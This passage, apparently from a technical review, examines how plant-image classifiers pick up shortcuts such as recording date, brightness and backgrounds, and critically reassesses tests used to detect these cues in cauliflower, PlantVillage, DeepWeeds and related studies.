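The recording date, each plant's position and the two diameters came from the GrowliFlower records. Position consists of the plot, row and column, and the plots are spread along the whole field. The researchers calculated average brightness by converting each picture to grey and averaging its pixels. They also estimated the amount of weeds from the pictures, since nobody had recorded it.

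The comparison included three models. The base model is the ResNet18 trained on cauliflower pictures, and the adjusted model adds the rule that reverses predictions in one cluster of saliency maps. The third is a ResNet18 trained only on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs.

| Property | Base model | Adjusted model | ImageNet model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording date | Used | Not detected | Not detected |
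| Average brightness | Used | Used | Not detected |
| Plot | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected |
| Column | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected |
| Row | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected |
| Head diameter | Used | Used | Not detected |
| Plant diameter | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected |
| Weeds ratio | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected |

Penzel and colleagues consider most of these results reassuring. Farmers judge readiness by head size, and both trained models appear to have learned something about it even though leaves hide the head. Plant diameter is a poor guide to head size, and neither model seems to use it. The results for date and brightness are worrying because these features describe when and how someone took the picture.

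Brightness and date overlap considerably. The researchers estimated the mutual information between them at about 0.763, where zero would mean that brightness gives no information about the date. They do not state the unit, but if it is nats, the usual unit for such estimators, the maximum for four dates is 1.386, and brightness would supply at least 55% of the information needed to identify the date. They suggest that weather links the two, since sunny flights produce brighter pictures. The date also carries information about growth that brightness does not.

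Chance is unlikely to explain all five "used" verdicts. Applying three tests to eight properties in each of three models gives 72 results, and at a threshold of 0.01 we would expect fewer than one false alarm, even before any vote. If some of the verdicts are wrong, something other than the model's use of the property probably links it to the score.

### How the scores change with date, brightness and head size

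The tests do not show whether higher brightness raises or lowers the score. To find out, Penzel and colleagues plotted the score against each property the tests had flagged, with separate plots for ready and unready plants. For the date, they showed the average score and its spread on each of the four days. For brightness and head diameter, they averaged the score over a sliding window of values.

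The base model's scores rose with the date in both classes, and the adjusted model's scores rose less. Brightness made only a slight difference for ready plants, but both trained models gave clearly higher readiness scores to unready plants above a brightness of about 70. This error is costly if it leads a grower to cut heads too early. The increase was smaller in the adjusted model, so the researchers conclude that the adjustment reduced the biases caused by the conditions on the day.

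Among unready plants, scores also rose with head diameter, as they should in a good model. The pattern was less clear among ready plants, whose scores became more uncertain as the heads got larger. The researchers think this could be because few ready plants had small heads.

The plots for unready plants include only three dates, ending on 30 August, while those for ready plants continue to 3 September. Every test plant photographed on 3 September appears to have been ready. A model that recognised that day from the light and answered "ready" every time would have made no mistakes on that day's plants.

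Penzel and colleagues note that their plots are not causal explanations. Each plot compares different plants on different days, so it does not show how one plant's score would change if only the brightness changed.

### How a model that reads only head size can appear to use the date

The label has two values, but a cauliflower matures gradually. A plant four days from harvest and another two weeks away are both labelled "not ready", so holding the label fixed does not hold maturity fixed. Unready plants keep growing, so those photographed later tend to have larger heads.

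Suppose a model reads head size perfectly and nothing else, and its score is the head diameter in centimetres divided by 20. Here are six invented plants, all correctly labelled "not ready":

| Date | Head diameter | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 23 August | 4 cm | 0.20 |
| 23 August | 6 cm | 0.30 |
| 23 August | 8 cm | 0.40 |
| 30 August | 6 cm | 0.30 |
| 30 August | 8 cm | 0.40 |
| 30 August | 10 cm | 0.50 |

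The average score is 0.30 on the first date and 0.40 on the second. With enough plants following this pattern, a conditional independence test would reject independence, and the researchers would record that the model uses the date, even though its only information about the date is the size of the head. Among plants with the same head size, the score doesn't vary with the date. An 8 cm head, for example, scores 0.40 on both days.

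The method's reasoning fails here because the label is not the only possible common cause. As time passes, the date changes and the heads grow, so even within a class the date can be correlated with the score of a model that uses only the heads. Reimers and colleagues partly anticipate this problem when they warn that the method will also flag a property that contains a relevant one. But they divide the properties of an image into the one under test and those independent of it, and in a growing crop hardly anything that changes over time is independent of the date.

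The same objection applies to brightness. If the sunny flights came later, unready plants in bright pictures would have larger heads. The change at a brightness of about 70 does not rule this out, because pictures above and below that value may come largely from different days.

The objection also applies to the most encouraging result. A model that used only the date might give every plant a score of 0.30 on 23 August and 0.40 on 30 August. In the table above, the 4 cm head would then score 0.30, the 6 cm and 8 cm heads would average 0.35, and the 10 cm head would score 0.40. Scores would rise with head diameter, and the test could indicate that the model uses head size. We would therefore also expect Penzel and colleagues' result from a model that had learned only the date, although they take it as confirmation that the models learned the important feature of the task.

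The tests did not flag the plot, which is some evidence against this objection. Penzel and colleagues point out that plants in different plots may be at different stages of development. If differences in maturity within a class were enough to trigger the tests, we might expect them to flag the plot too. But the differences between plots may have been small compared with those over twelve days, or the tests may have missed them.

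The researchers had the measurements for two better tests. They could hold the label and head diameter fixed and check whether the date still helps to predict the score. They could also compare plants with the same label photographed on the same day, and check whether head diameter helps to predict the score. But leaves and stems also change as a plant matures, so a model might respond to these instead of the date, and dividing 194 images into finer groups would make real effects harder to detect. Still, finding that larger heads had higher scores among unready plants photographed in the same hour would be much better evidence that the model uses information about heads.

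### Why "not detected" does not mean "not used"

A test on 194 images can easily miss a modest effect. If the true correlation between a property and the score within each class were 0.15, a test for a linear relationship with a significance threshold of 0.01 would detect it in only about three out of ten samples of this size. If the correlation were 0.20, the test would detect it a little more than half the time. The effective sample size is probably smaller than 194, because one plant could appear up to four times, as unready on the earlier dates and as ready on its harvest date.

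Errors in measuring the property make it harder to detect whether the model uses it, and the measure of weeds has large errors. The software divides each picture into about 250 patches of similar colour and sorts them by their average colour. It counts turquoise-tinted patches as cauliflower, greener ones as weeds, and brownish ones as soil or dead leaves. Penzel and colleagues acknowledge that changes in light cause mistakes, but after looking at the pictures they judge that the method generally works well.

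The weeds ratio also doesn't separate weeds from soil. It divides the number of weed and ground pixels by the number of cauliflower pixels, so a plant on bare soil can have the same ratio as one surrounded by weeds. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether the model responds to weeds. A more informative test would have a person mark the weeds in a few hundred pictures, or at least leave the soil out of the ratio.

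This method cannot detect some shortcuts, however many images are used. If every picture of corn rust has a black background, as in PlantVillage, the background does not vary once the label is fixed, so the test will not flag it even if the network uses nothing else. The test also fails when a model always gives ready plants a score of 1 and unready plants a score of 0. The score does not vary within a class, so every property will appear unused. The method works best when the link between cue and label is imperfect and the model's scores vary within each class.

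This weakens the comparison between the base and adjusted models. The adjustment reversed predictions that were mostly wrong. Removing errors makes the scores within each class more alike, so there is less variation left for the date to explain. The date could drop out of the table for this reason alone, without any change in what the network itself reads from the picture. (If the adjustment relied on saliency maps of the true class, the reversal also used the answers, which would make the comparison worthless as a guide to new plants.)

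The two models' test results for the date may also differ less than they appear to. A p-value of 0.009 counts as "used" and one of 0.011 does not, and Penzel and colleagues do not publish the values. To claim that the adjustment reduced the model's dependence on the date, they would need to test the difference between the two models directly. The plots show a weaker trend in the adjusted model, but this could reflect fewer errors rather than a change in how the model uses the date.

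The ImageNet model is a weak control for similar reasons. Its scores were almost constant, as we would expect from a network not trained to judge cauliflowers. Its lack of dependence supports the claim that the other models acquired theirs during training on cauliflower pictures, but does not show whether they learned about heads or about the weather. A better control would be a network trained on the same pictures with the labels shuffled within each date, so that it could learn from the date but not from the plants. If the tests still gave a positive result for head diameter, we would know that they cannot distinguish use of head diameter from use of the date.

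Networks with ImageNet weights can also respond to irrelevant cues. Penzel and Denzler pasted colourful patches into pictures of melanomas and tested these networks against networks trained on patch-free skin pictures. In three of four designs, the ImageNet version responded several times more strongly to the patches. In the fourth, ResNet18, the two responded almost equally. They suggest that colour is useful for recognising everyday objects, and that the other networks learned to ignore it by training on unbiased skin pictures.

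### What brightening the same picture would add

Brightness is easier to test than the date because a tester can change it in a picture after the flight. The tester can take a picture of an unready plant with an average brightness of 60, multiply its pixel values until the average is 80, and run the model on both versions. The plant, the head and the date are identical in both, so if the readiness score rises from 0.40 to 0.60, the brighter pixels caused the rise. If the score stays at 0.40 for this plant and changes as little for most others, the pattern in the plots probably came from differences between plants or days.

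This is an intervention, and it answers a different question from a conditional independence test. Penzel and Denzler include the cauliflower study among those whose explanations are "strictly associational", and they designed their later method to avoid that limitation. They change one property of an image in small steps, record the model's output at each step, and calculate

effect = (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|) / n

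where each g is the slope of the output at one step. If brightening a picture in ten equal steps raises the score steadily from 0.40 to 0.60, every slope is 0.02 and so is the effect. The absolute values matter because a score that rises and then falls would otherwise seem not to have changed. To rule out random fluctuation, they shuffle the order of the outputs 10,000 times and check whether the real order has an unusual effect.

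In one example from the cats and dogs experiment, researchers gradually darkened the fur of a light-coloured dog using image-editing software that follows written instructions. The predicted class changed for both networks trained on biased pictures but stayed "dog" for the unbiased network. The effect was 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the biased networks and 0.0099 for the unbiased one, a difference too small to do more than barely distinguish them. The curves showed the difference clearly, because only those of the biased networks crossed the line between the two classes.

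Background brightness is the closest parallel to the cauliflower case. A majority of the conditional independence tests indicated that both biased networks used it. When Penzel and Denzler changed the background of the same dog picture, the effects were statistically significant but tiny, at 0.00013 or less for the biased networks, and no answer changed. A model can therefore "use" a property in the statistical sense but depend on it too little for a user to notice. The cauliflower results do not show whether brightness has a similarly small effect or one large enough to send workers to cut unripe heads.

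Interventions can also change features they were meant to leave alone. When Penzel and Denzler used editing software to change the background but not the fur, it sometimes changed the animal more than the background, and in one case it replaced the animal completely. They switched to a simple calculation that brightened or darkened the pixels towards the edges of the picture. At the strongest settings, this made even the unbiased network classify some dogs as cats, perhaps because it altered the animals as well.

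Brightening a whole cauliflower picture needs no such software, but it does not reproduce sunshine, which also deepens shadows and shifts colours. A large change can make a healthy leaf look diseased, so it would be sensible to keep the edits within the range of brightness found in the real pictures and to look at the results before trusting them. It would also be necessary to edit many pictures, because the same edit can affect a model's answer for one picture and not another. In another experiment, Penzel and Denzler turned the hair in portraits grey, and networks trained to judge age often changed their answer for one young person but almost never for another.

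The recording date is harder to manipulate because it is not a single feature of the image. Researchers can change the light, but they cannot easily make a plant look a week older without also changing the signs of maturity that a harvest model should use. To separate the date from maturity, they would need photographs of plants at the same stage on different dates, or at different stages on the same date, and a farm with several plantings can supply both.

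### Giving a model the date on purpose

A later harvest-readiness model for the same field deliberately uses time. It receives up to 11 pictures of each plant taken as it grew, rather than just one, along with the plant's age in days since planting. A ResNet18 reduces each picture to 32 numbers, the software adds a code for the age, and two further layers combine the results into a prediction. The developers included the age so that the model could tell a young plant from a poorly developed one. A picture alone may not show whether a small plant is a normal one at 30 days or a stunted one at 80.

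The model reached 85.7% accuracy on the validation images when given all 11 pictures, about four percentage points higher than a version given one picture. The developers then used GroupSHAP to look for flights they could omit. GroupSHAP measures how much each picture in the series changes the model's output, averaged over different combinations of the other pictures. It replaces pictures missing from a combination with values from random training examples.

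As a simplified example, suppose there are two pictures, A and B, and the average score is 0.60 with neither, 0.70 with only A, 0.65 with only B, and 0.80 with both. Adding A raises the score by 0.10 without B and by 0.15 with B, so A's contribution is the average of the two, 0.125. B's contribution is the average of 0.05 and 0.10, or 0.075. The two contributions add up to the full increase of 0.20.

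The developers repeatedly removed the flight that changed the score least on average, in either direction, and retrained the model. They always kept the earliest and latest flights. They first removed the flights at 50 and 65 days after planting, when the head is growing under the leaves and the plant changes little on the outside. Accuracy peaked at 89.3% with seven pictures.

That figure also comes from the validation images, which the developers had used to choose between versions of the model. On the separate test images, the same model was 76.3% accurate. A model that used four pictures had done worse on the validation images but reached 78.9% on the test images, a lead of only about five plants out of 194. Kierdorf and Roscher's unadjusted single-picture model was 72.41% accurate on its test images, so using a series of pictures seems to help, but by far less than the gap between 72.41%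 and 89.3%.

It is also unclear how much the plant's age contributes to the model's accuracy. Even with one picture, the new design did better than the original ResNet18. The developers credit an extra layer, but the design also adds the plant's age, which could explain some of the improvement. In a field planted on one day, age and calendar date carry the same information, so a model given the age can identify the final harvest date, when apparently all the plants were ready. Training the same network with and without the age would show how much of its accuracy depends on that information.

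The date is still a legitimate input, since growers already use the planting date to decide when to start checking a field. A model that is given the crop's age is also easier to examine than one that infers the day from the light. A user can keep the pictures the same, change the age from 80 days to 90, and see how the score changes. If most of the plants switch from "not ready" to "ready", the model is relying mainly on age.

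That calendar may be good enough for booking a harvest crew, since the grower needs to know only roughly when most of the field will be ready. For choosing between neighbouring plants of the same age, the relevant measure is the model's accuracy among plants photographed on the same day.

A model that learns in one season to judge readiness by plant age can also predict readiness too early in a cool summer, when plants develop more slowly. The time-series paper recognises this problem and recommends using the plant's stage of development instead of the number of days when applying the model to other fields. Accumulated warmth since planting might be a better input than age, because the model would at least predict readiness later in a cold year.

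An undeclared date cue is more troublesome because the grower has no setting to correct. If the base cauliflower model does rely on brightness, a sunny morning early in the season could make an unripe field look ready. The time-series model had not been tested on another farm, and preliminary results suggested there was too little data for it to transfer to other fields. Its developers want to collect pictures in a wider range of weather and light. These would help most if some showed unready plants in bright sun and ready ones under cloud, because brightness would then no longer reliably predict the label.

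## Predicting the label without the plant

A tester who suspects that the background gives away the label can remove the plant from a picture and check whether a model still gets the label right. If a model can identify a leaf's disease from the tabletop around it, the tabletop must contain information about the disease. Unlike the independence tests on the cauliflower models, this *background-only test* doesn't require a list of suspect properties, and it produces an accuracy instead of a heat map that someone has to interpret. The accuracy is easy to misread, though, because a model can score well just by always giving the most common label.

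### A cue in the pictures or a habit of the model

Researchers use background-only tests to answer two questions. Training a new model only on backgrounds shows whether they contain a cue that predicts the label in that dataset. Showing backgrounds to a model already trained on whole images shows whether that model responds to the cue, which it may not if it recognises the plant well enough.

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, ran both tests on everyday photographs in nine equally sized classes, such as dogs, birds and vehicles, so guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. Networks trained on backgrounds alone were right about 40% to 50% of the time. The researchers then tested networks trained on whole pictures, using pictures in which the object was covered with tiles of its own background. Networks trained on these nine classes still classified 41.5% to 45.7%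 of the pictures correctly, but networks trained on the full ImageNet collection classified only 11.9% to 20.7% correctly. The test pictures were the same, so the difference was in how much the networks relied on backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues could not explain this difference. In preliminary experiments, neither the number of training pictures nor the fineness of the classes seemed to account for it.

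### Eight pixels from the edge of a leaf picture

Noyan trained a new model on just eight background pixels from each PlantVillage picture, four from the corners and four from the middles of the sides. These make up less than 0.1% of the background. The model was a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote on the answer. Each tree applies a series of simple tests, such as whether the top-left pixel is darker than a certain value. Noyan trained the forest on 80% of the pictures, without tuning it, and tested it on the rest.

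The forest chose the correct class out of 38 for 49.0% of the test pictures, compared with 2.6% for random guessing. As a control, Noyan repeated the procedure on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on uniform backgrounds. The forest scored 11.7% there, close to the 10% expected from guessing, so the method does not inherently produce high scores.

Unequal class sizes can't easily explain the forest's 49.0% score on leaves. A model that always named the largest class would reach that score only if about half of the pictures belonged to that one class, out of 38.

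Part of the score may come from recognising individual leaves, because Noyan's random split could put photographs of the same leaf in both the training and test sets. The random forest could then match that leaf's background and lighting without finding a cue shared by the whole class.

Noyan attributes the result mainly to capture bias, reasoning that a plain backdrop has no natural connection with any disease. The eight pixels aren't enough to confirm this, because their colour depends on both the surface and the light. The black backdrop behind corn rust, for example, is a difference in surface. The distinction matters because separating the leaf from its background removes the surface but not the effects of the light.

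To test that fix, Noyan trained new forests on a single number from each picture, its blur. They scored 11.7% using the blur of the whole picture, 10.8% using the background alone and 10.0% using the leaf alone. He concludes that removing the background does not remove capture bias. When Mohanty and colleagues removed the backgrounds, their network lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. It may have recognised the lesions, or it may have found the same capture cues on the leaf.

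The principle is sound, but the blur scores are weak evidence for it. Noyan compares them only with the 2.6% for random guessing, which a forest can beat without any useful cue by favouring the larger classes. Shuffling the blur values among the pictures and retraining the forest would show how much of the 10.0% comes from blur. Even then, the score for the leaf alone would be ambiguous, because measured sharpness can depend on veins and spots as well as the camera's focus.

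Adding more pictures can also create a new cue. Noyan cites an extended version of PlantVillage with 58 classes, of which 28 contain only laboratory pictures and 18 only field pictures. A model that recognises a laboratory backdrop can rule out the 18 field-only classes without examining the leaf.

### Patches from eight collections

Noyan's forest shows that PlantVillage contains a cue, but no grower would use a forest trained on border pixels. Dalal and colleagues tested four commonly used networks (ResNet50V2, DenseNet121, InceptionV3 and VGG16). The networks were already trained on ImageNet, and the researchers trained them further on whole pictures from each of eight collections. They then cut five patches of 20 by 20 pixels from every test picture, one from each corner and one from the centre, enlarged them to the networks' input size, and had the networks predict the original picture's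 class from the patches. The networks had not been trained on patches.

The table gives the average accuracy of the four networks. "Equal-odds chance" is 1/K, where K is the number of classes.

| Collection | Classes | Whole pictures | Patches: mean (range) | Equal-odds chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeedCrop | 2 | 92.2% | 91.1% (85.6–92.4%) | 50.0% |
| DeepWeeds | 9 | 68.1% | 51.7% (51.3–55.0%) | 11.1% |
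| OpenSprayer | 2 | 93.4% | 70.2% (58.4–80.6%) | 50.0% |
| Cassava | 5 | 71.3% | 33.6% (16.0–55.8%) | 20.0% |
| Sugarcane | 11 | 77.5% | 16.9% (11.4–22.8%) | 9.1% |
| PlantVillage | 15 | 87.5% | 12.9% (9.1–19.1%) | 6.7% |
| Oxford 102 (flowers) | 102 | 86.2% | 1.7% (0.6–3.9%) | 0.98% |
| PlantDoc | 27 | 44.0% | 3.7% (2.0–7.1%) | 3.7% |

Dalal and colleagues call a collection's contextual bias high if the mean for patches is at least 10 percentage points above equal-odds chance, and moderate if it is 3 to 10 points above. The first four collections have high bias by this measure, and WeedCrop and DeepWeeds have the most, at about 41 points above chance. The researchers chose the thresholds to summarise these results and do not propose them as a general standard.

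Equal-odds chance is a fair comparison only if the classes are the same size. Otherwise a model can beat it by always giving the same answer. The majority-class baseline allows for this:

majority-class baseline = (pictures in the largest class) / (all pictures)

If 90 of 100 pictures show crops and 10 show weeds, a model that always answers "crop" is 90% accurate. Guessing either label with equal odds would be 50% accurate on average, so the model seems to be 40 points better than chance although it has learned nothing about the pictures.

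### DeepWeeds and the answer "no weed here"

*DeepWeeds* (Olsen, Konovalov and colleagues, 2018) reports that the collection has 17,509 pictures from eight sites in northern Australia. Each of the eight weed species has between 1,009 and 1,125 pictures, and the remaining 9,106 form a "negative" class of other plants and bare background. Always answering "negative" is therefore right for 9,106 / 17,509 = 52.0% of the pictures, slightly better than the networks' average of 51.7% on patches.

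Dalal and colleagues' other measurements fit a network that labels almost every patch "negative". A network that always did so would get all the negative pictures right and none of the eight weeds, so its average accuracy per class would be 100% / 9 = 11.1%. The researchers found averages close to 11.2%, their figure for random guessing. When they repeated the test with an equal number of pictures from each class, the networks' accuracy fell to about 11.1%, which is what a constant answer would score. They conclude that the class sizes account for much of the DeepWeeds result, but they leave the collection in the high-bias group.

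"Negative" is also the sensible prediction for a patch of soil, because Olsen and colleagues put background without a target weed in that class and the network was trained on those labels. The test counts this prediction as wrong whenever the original picture had a weed outside the patch.

The collection may still contain a strong background cue, because most species were photographed at only one or two sites. All 1,031 pictures of parkinsonia were taken at Cluden, and 1,072 of the 1,074 pictures of Siam weed at Black River. Olsen and colleagues tried to keep a site's scenery from giving away the presence of a weed by collecting about as many negative pictures as weed pictures at each site. Their counts suggest this worked, because negatives are the largest class at all eight sites. Someone who knew only the site would therefore do best by always answering "negative", and would score the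 same 52.0%.

Despite the balance, the site is still a strong predictor of the species. Without looking at the pictures, you could name the most common weed at each site and be right for 6,377 of the 8,403 pictures that show one of the eight weeds, or 76%. Always naming the most common species overall would be right for 13%.

The patch test could easily miss this cue. A network that recognised Black River from its soil would still assign "negative" a slightly higher probability than Siam weed, so it would predict "negative" whether or not the test set was balanced. Training a new model to classify corner patches from only the weed pictures into the eight species would show whether the soil reveals the site.

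Dalal and colleagues' DeepWeeds networks were also much less accurate than the best available. They averaged 68.1% on whole pictures after at most ten passes through the training set, whereas a similar network trained by Olsen and colleagues improved for about 100 passes and reached 95.7%. A better-trained network might rely on backgrounds either more or less than these did.

### What is left after balancing

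OpenSprayer contains images for deciding where to spray. Its patch accuracy of 70.2% looks less striking than the DeepWeeds result but is better evidence that the patches contain information about the label. When Dalal and colleagues balanced the two classes, all four networks stayed clearly above the 50% that a network would score by always giving the same answer.

Dalal and colleagues do not give the class sizes for OpenSprayer or WeedCrop, but it is possible to estimate them from their results for random guessing. They report F1, a score for each class that combines precision (how often the model is right when it names the class) with recall (how many of the class's pictures it finds). If the larger of two classes makes up a share p of the pictures, guessing with equal odds gives an average F1 of

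½ × [p / (p + 0.5) + (1 − p) / (1.5 − p)]

Their figure of 44.8% for OpenSprayer implies that p is about 81%, and their 38.7% for WeedCrop implies about 93%. (The same reasoning applied to the known class sizes of DeepWeeds gives 9.0%, which matches the published figure.)

On OpenSprayer, the networks were less accurate on patches than a constant answer would have been, yet their answers still contained information about the class. A model that scores below the majority-class baseline may therefore still have learned something from the background, but its accuracy on the unbalanced pictures is not evidence that it has.

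For WeedCrop, the average of 91.1% on patches is about what a network would get by always predicting the larger class, and the 92.2% on whole pictures is no better than this baseline. After balancing, InceptionV3 and ResNet50V2 had an accuracy near 50%, an average precision near 25% and an average F1 near 33%, the values a network would get by always predicting the same class.

DenseNet121 and VGG16 retained some signal on WeedCrop after balancing, with an average precision of 77% to 78% and an F1 of about 45% to 54%. These figures are consistent with networks that identified the rarer class in roughly 12% to 22% of its patches and almost never assigned that class to other patches. The test set has only about 560 pictures, of which perhaps 40 belong to the rarer class, so the signal at each patch position may come from just five to nine pictures. Dalal and colleagues drew only one balanced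 sample per test, and they acknowledge that small samples could make the results unstable. Some signal also remained on Cassava after balancing, most clearly for ResNet50V2.

The source of the OpenSprayer signal is unknown. It could be soil colour, the density of the surrounding plants, the light or the weed itself. Dalal and colleagues note that a corner or centre patch may contain part of a plant that fills much of the picture. A person could sort the patches by eye and repeat the test on those without any weed. If the accuracy stayed about the same, the background would be the likely source.

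### Why enlarged patches can hide a reliance on background

A patch 20 pixels wide has to be stretched to about 11 times its width to fill the input of three of the networks, and 15 times for InceptionV3. The result is a blurry close-up that looks little like the whole pictures the network learned from. A network may give the same answer for all such close-ups even if the same soil, at its normal size around a plant, would influence its decision.

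Xiao and colleagues found that a network can score close to chance on backgrounds alone and still be influenced by them when an object is present. Besides covering the objects, they cut them out and pasted them onto new backgrounds. An EfficientNet-B0 trained on ImageNet scored 11.9% on backgrounds alone, barely above the 11.1% expected from guessing. But it classified 79.7% of objects correctly on backgrounds from their own class and only 67.8% on backgrounds from random classes. A ResNet-50 scored higher on backgrounds alone, at 17.8%, but lost only 6.0 points when the backgrounds came from random classes. Ranking the two networks by their background-only scores would therefore wrongly identify the ResNet-50 as the one that depended more on a matching background.

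A low score on patches is therefore weak evidence that a network ignores the background. A high score is much better evidence that the network responds to something in the patch, if the score stays high after balancing and the patch contains no plant. Pasting the same leaf onto different backdrops avoids the strange close-ups and tests more directly whether the surroundings can change the diagnosis, which is what a grower cares about.

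### A network trained to ignore the backdrop

Molhi, Gupta and Algumaei (2026), in *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection Using EfficientNet-B0*, tried to reduce a network's use of the background and then tested the result. They used a version of PlantVillage with 20,638 pictures of tomato, potato and pepper leaves in 15 classes. An EfficientNet-B0 trained on the original pictures reached 99.13% test accuracy. They then separated each leaf from its backdrop by colour and continued training the network on equal numbers of original pictures, leaves on black, and leaves on blurred random noise.

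They tested the final network on 3,109 pictures in three versions:

| Version of the test pictures | Accuracy | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.97% | 99.0% |
| Leaf only | 96.62% | 96.4% |
| Background only | 23.58% | 25.9% |

The network was getting some information from the background-only pictures, since unequal class sizes do not fully explain its score on them. The largest class has 3,209 pictures, so always naming that class would be right 15.5% of the time and give an average F1 of about 2%.

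That information may have come from the leaf. The researchers made these pictures by blacking out the leaf, so its outline is still visible, and they acknowledge that this could help the network. If the network can tell from the outline that the leaf is from a pepper plant, for example, only two of the 15 classes remain possible. The colour method can also fail on leaves that are not green or are badly discoloured, so it may have left some diseased tissue in the background. Xiao and colleagues avoided the outline problem by covering a whole rectangle around the object with tiles of background.

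Molhi and colleagues summarise their result with a "background bias coefficient":

(accuracy on originals − accuracy on backgrounds) / accuracy on originals = (98.97 − 23.58) / 98.97 = 0.762

A higher value means less bias, despite the name. The formula measures the proportion of accuracy lost when the leaf is removed, but they interpret 0.762 to mean that about 76.2% of the network's predictive ability comes from the leaf. By that reasoning, 2.4% would come from the background, since the same calculation gives (98.97 − 96.62) / 98.97 = 0.024. The two shares add up to only 78.6% because the leaf and the background can both indicate the right answer for the same picture, so removing either one may not change the prediction.

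The coefficient also depends on the number of classes. If a network learned nothing from backgrounds and guessed evenly among 15 classes, it would score 6.7% on background-only pictures, and its coefficient would be 0.93. With two classes, it would score 50% and have a coefficient of 0.49. A coefficient of 0.49 would imply that about half of the network's ability came from the background, although the network had not used the background at all.

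Molhi and colleagues present these results as evidence that their training reduced background bias. But they report the three-version test only for the final network, so we can't tell whether the 23.58% is lower than it was before the extra training. Molhi's code release, *majedmolhi/plant-disease-background-bias* (2026), includes both stages of training and the full test, so anyone with the pictures could run the missing comparison. The leaf-only score also has no earlier score to compare with, and we would expect the network to do well on leaves against black because they made up a third of the pictures in the final stage.

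The training may also not remove the cue, because the noise behind the leaves is uninformative about the disease but never misleading. If a class usually has a purplish backdrop, the network never sees that backdrop behind a leaf from another class. It can learn to rely on the leaf when the background is noise or black, and still use the backdrop in ordinary pictures. Xiao and colleagues pasted objects onto real backgrounds from randomly chosen classes, which made the background misleading most of the time. A network trained on those pictures scored about 15% on backgrounds alone, compared with 41.5% to 45.7% for networks trained on ordinary pictures of the same classes.

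### Three scores for PlantVillage backgrounds

Noyan's 49.0%, Dalal and colleagues' 12.9% and Molhi and colleagues' 23.58% all describe PlantVillage backgrounds, but they measure different things.

| Study | Classes | Training pictures | Test input | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noyan | 38 | Eight border pixels | Eight border pixels | 49.0% |
| Dalal and colleagues | 15 | Whole pictures | Enlarged patches, including the centre | 12.9% |
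| Molhi and colleagues | 15 | Whole pictures, leaves on black, leaves on noise | Backdrop with a leaf-shaped hole | 23.58% |

Noyan's random forest was trained only on border pixels, so its score shows how much a simple model can predict from the background. The networks in the other two studies were trained on pictures with leaves in them, so they need not have learned to use the background if the leaf was a better guide to the class. A network could score 12.9% on patches from a collection whose borders are enough to predict the class half the time, either because it hasn't learned to use that information or because it can't use it when the patches are enlarged so much.

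Without a balanced test, the 12.9% score on PlantVillage does not establish that the networks used the background. Always naming the largest class would score 15.5% if Dalal and colleagues' 15-class version has the same class sizes as Molhi and colleagues'. Dalal and colleagues call PlantVillage's bias moderate because the score is 6.2 points above random guessing with equal odds for each class. They ran the balanced test only on the four collections with the largest margins, which did not include PlantVillage.

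Molhi and colleagues' network scored higher than Dalal and colleagues' networks, even though its training was meant to reduce its use of the background. Each of its test pictures also showed far more, including the outline of the leaf and the whole backdrop at normal size, so these two scores don't show which network relied more on the background when diagnosing an ordinary picture.

### What hidden neurons respond to in a patch

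Accuracy on patches does not show which visual property a network responds to. In *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026) looked for such properties inside the four network designs, using patches from five of the eight collections. They treated each feature map in a layer as a neuron and averaged its values to get one activation per patch. They chose 50 neurons from each of three layers per network, selecting neurons whose activations varied a lot and were correlated with the network's confidence.

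The researchers also measured edges, texture and other properties of every patch. For each neuron, software looked for a rule, such as "edge strength is between these two values", that separated the patches that activated it strongly from those that activated it weakly. The researchers then tested the rule on patches they had set aside. They accepted the pairing of neuron and property if the neuron was significantly more active on patches that fitted the rule and the difference was at least medium in size.

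The researchers could test 48,013 pairs, of which 13,164 (27.4%) passed. The average pass rate fell from 40.2% in the middle layers to 12.0% in the deepest ones. Edge measurements had the highest pass rate, 64.5%, but the researchers tested them only in the middle layers, where most properties did well.

The pass rates did not follow the bias that the patch accuracies had suggested:

| Collection | Patch accuracy above equal-odds chance | Pairs that passed |
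|---|---|---|
| WeedCrop | 41.1 points | 29.0% |
| OpenSprayer | 20.2 points | 22.0% |
| Cassava | 13.6 points | 19.2% |
| Sugarcane | 7.8 points | 40.5% |
| Oxford 102 | 0.7 points | 28.0% |

This mismatch is not surprising, because a neuron that responds to edges will respond to them in soil as well as on a leaf, whether or not the soil helps predict the class. Networks trained on the Oxford flowers have many neurons that respond to measurable properties of a patch, although the patches barely help the networks classify the flower. The margins in the table are also a poor measure of bias, since the WeedCrop margin comes largely from unequal class sizes, so even a perfect measure of how networks represent backgrounds might not match these margins.

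In a pair that passes, the property accompanies the neuron's activity, but the neuron may have little effect on the network's prediction. Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi acknowledge that their associations do not establish which features influence a classification. They suggest changing or removing a property of the background and checking whether the prediction changes.

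## Experiments that change the training

Researchers can change one feature of the training data, retrain the network and compare the two versions. If the two runs differ only in the backdrop behind the leaves, the backdrop must have caused any consistent difference between the resulting networks. Maps and correlations can't establish this, because the cues in the original data vary together with other things, as the date did with head size in the cauliflower field.

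A change to the training data often alters more than the researcher intended. Training also involves random choices, such as the starting values of the filters, so two networks trained on identical data differ a little. The software derives these choices from a number called the seed, and repeating the training with several seeds shows how much the results can differ by chance alone.

### A grape disease with oversized boxes

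Wang (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset*, retrained a detector, a network that draws boxes around objects and gives each box a class and a confidence between 0 and 1. The training pictures came from a public collection of 3,288 grape pictures, with 11,995 boxes around signs of six diseases. No individual box was wrong, but the annotators followed different standards for different classes. They boxed individual lesions for five of the diseases, but mostly whole leaves for mosaic virus, which mottles the whole leaf. The median box covered 0.57% of the picture for black rot, 8.12% for botrytis (a grey mould), and 43.16% for mosaic virus, with the other three diseases between black rot and botrytis.

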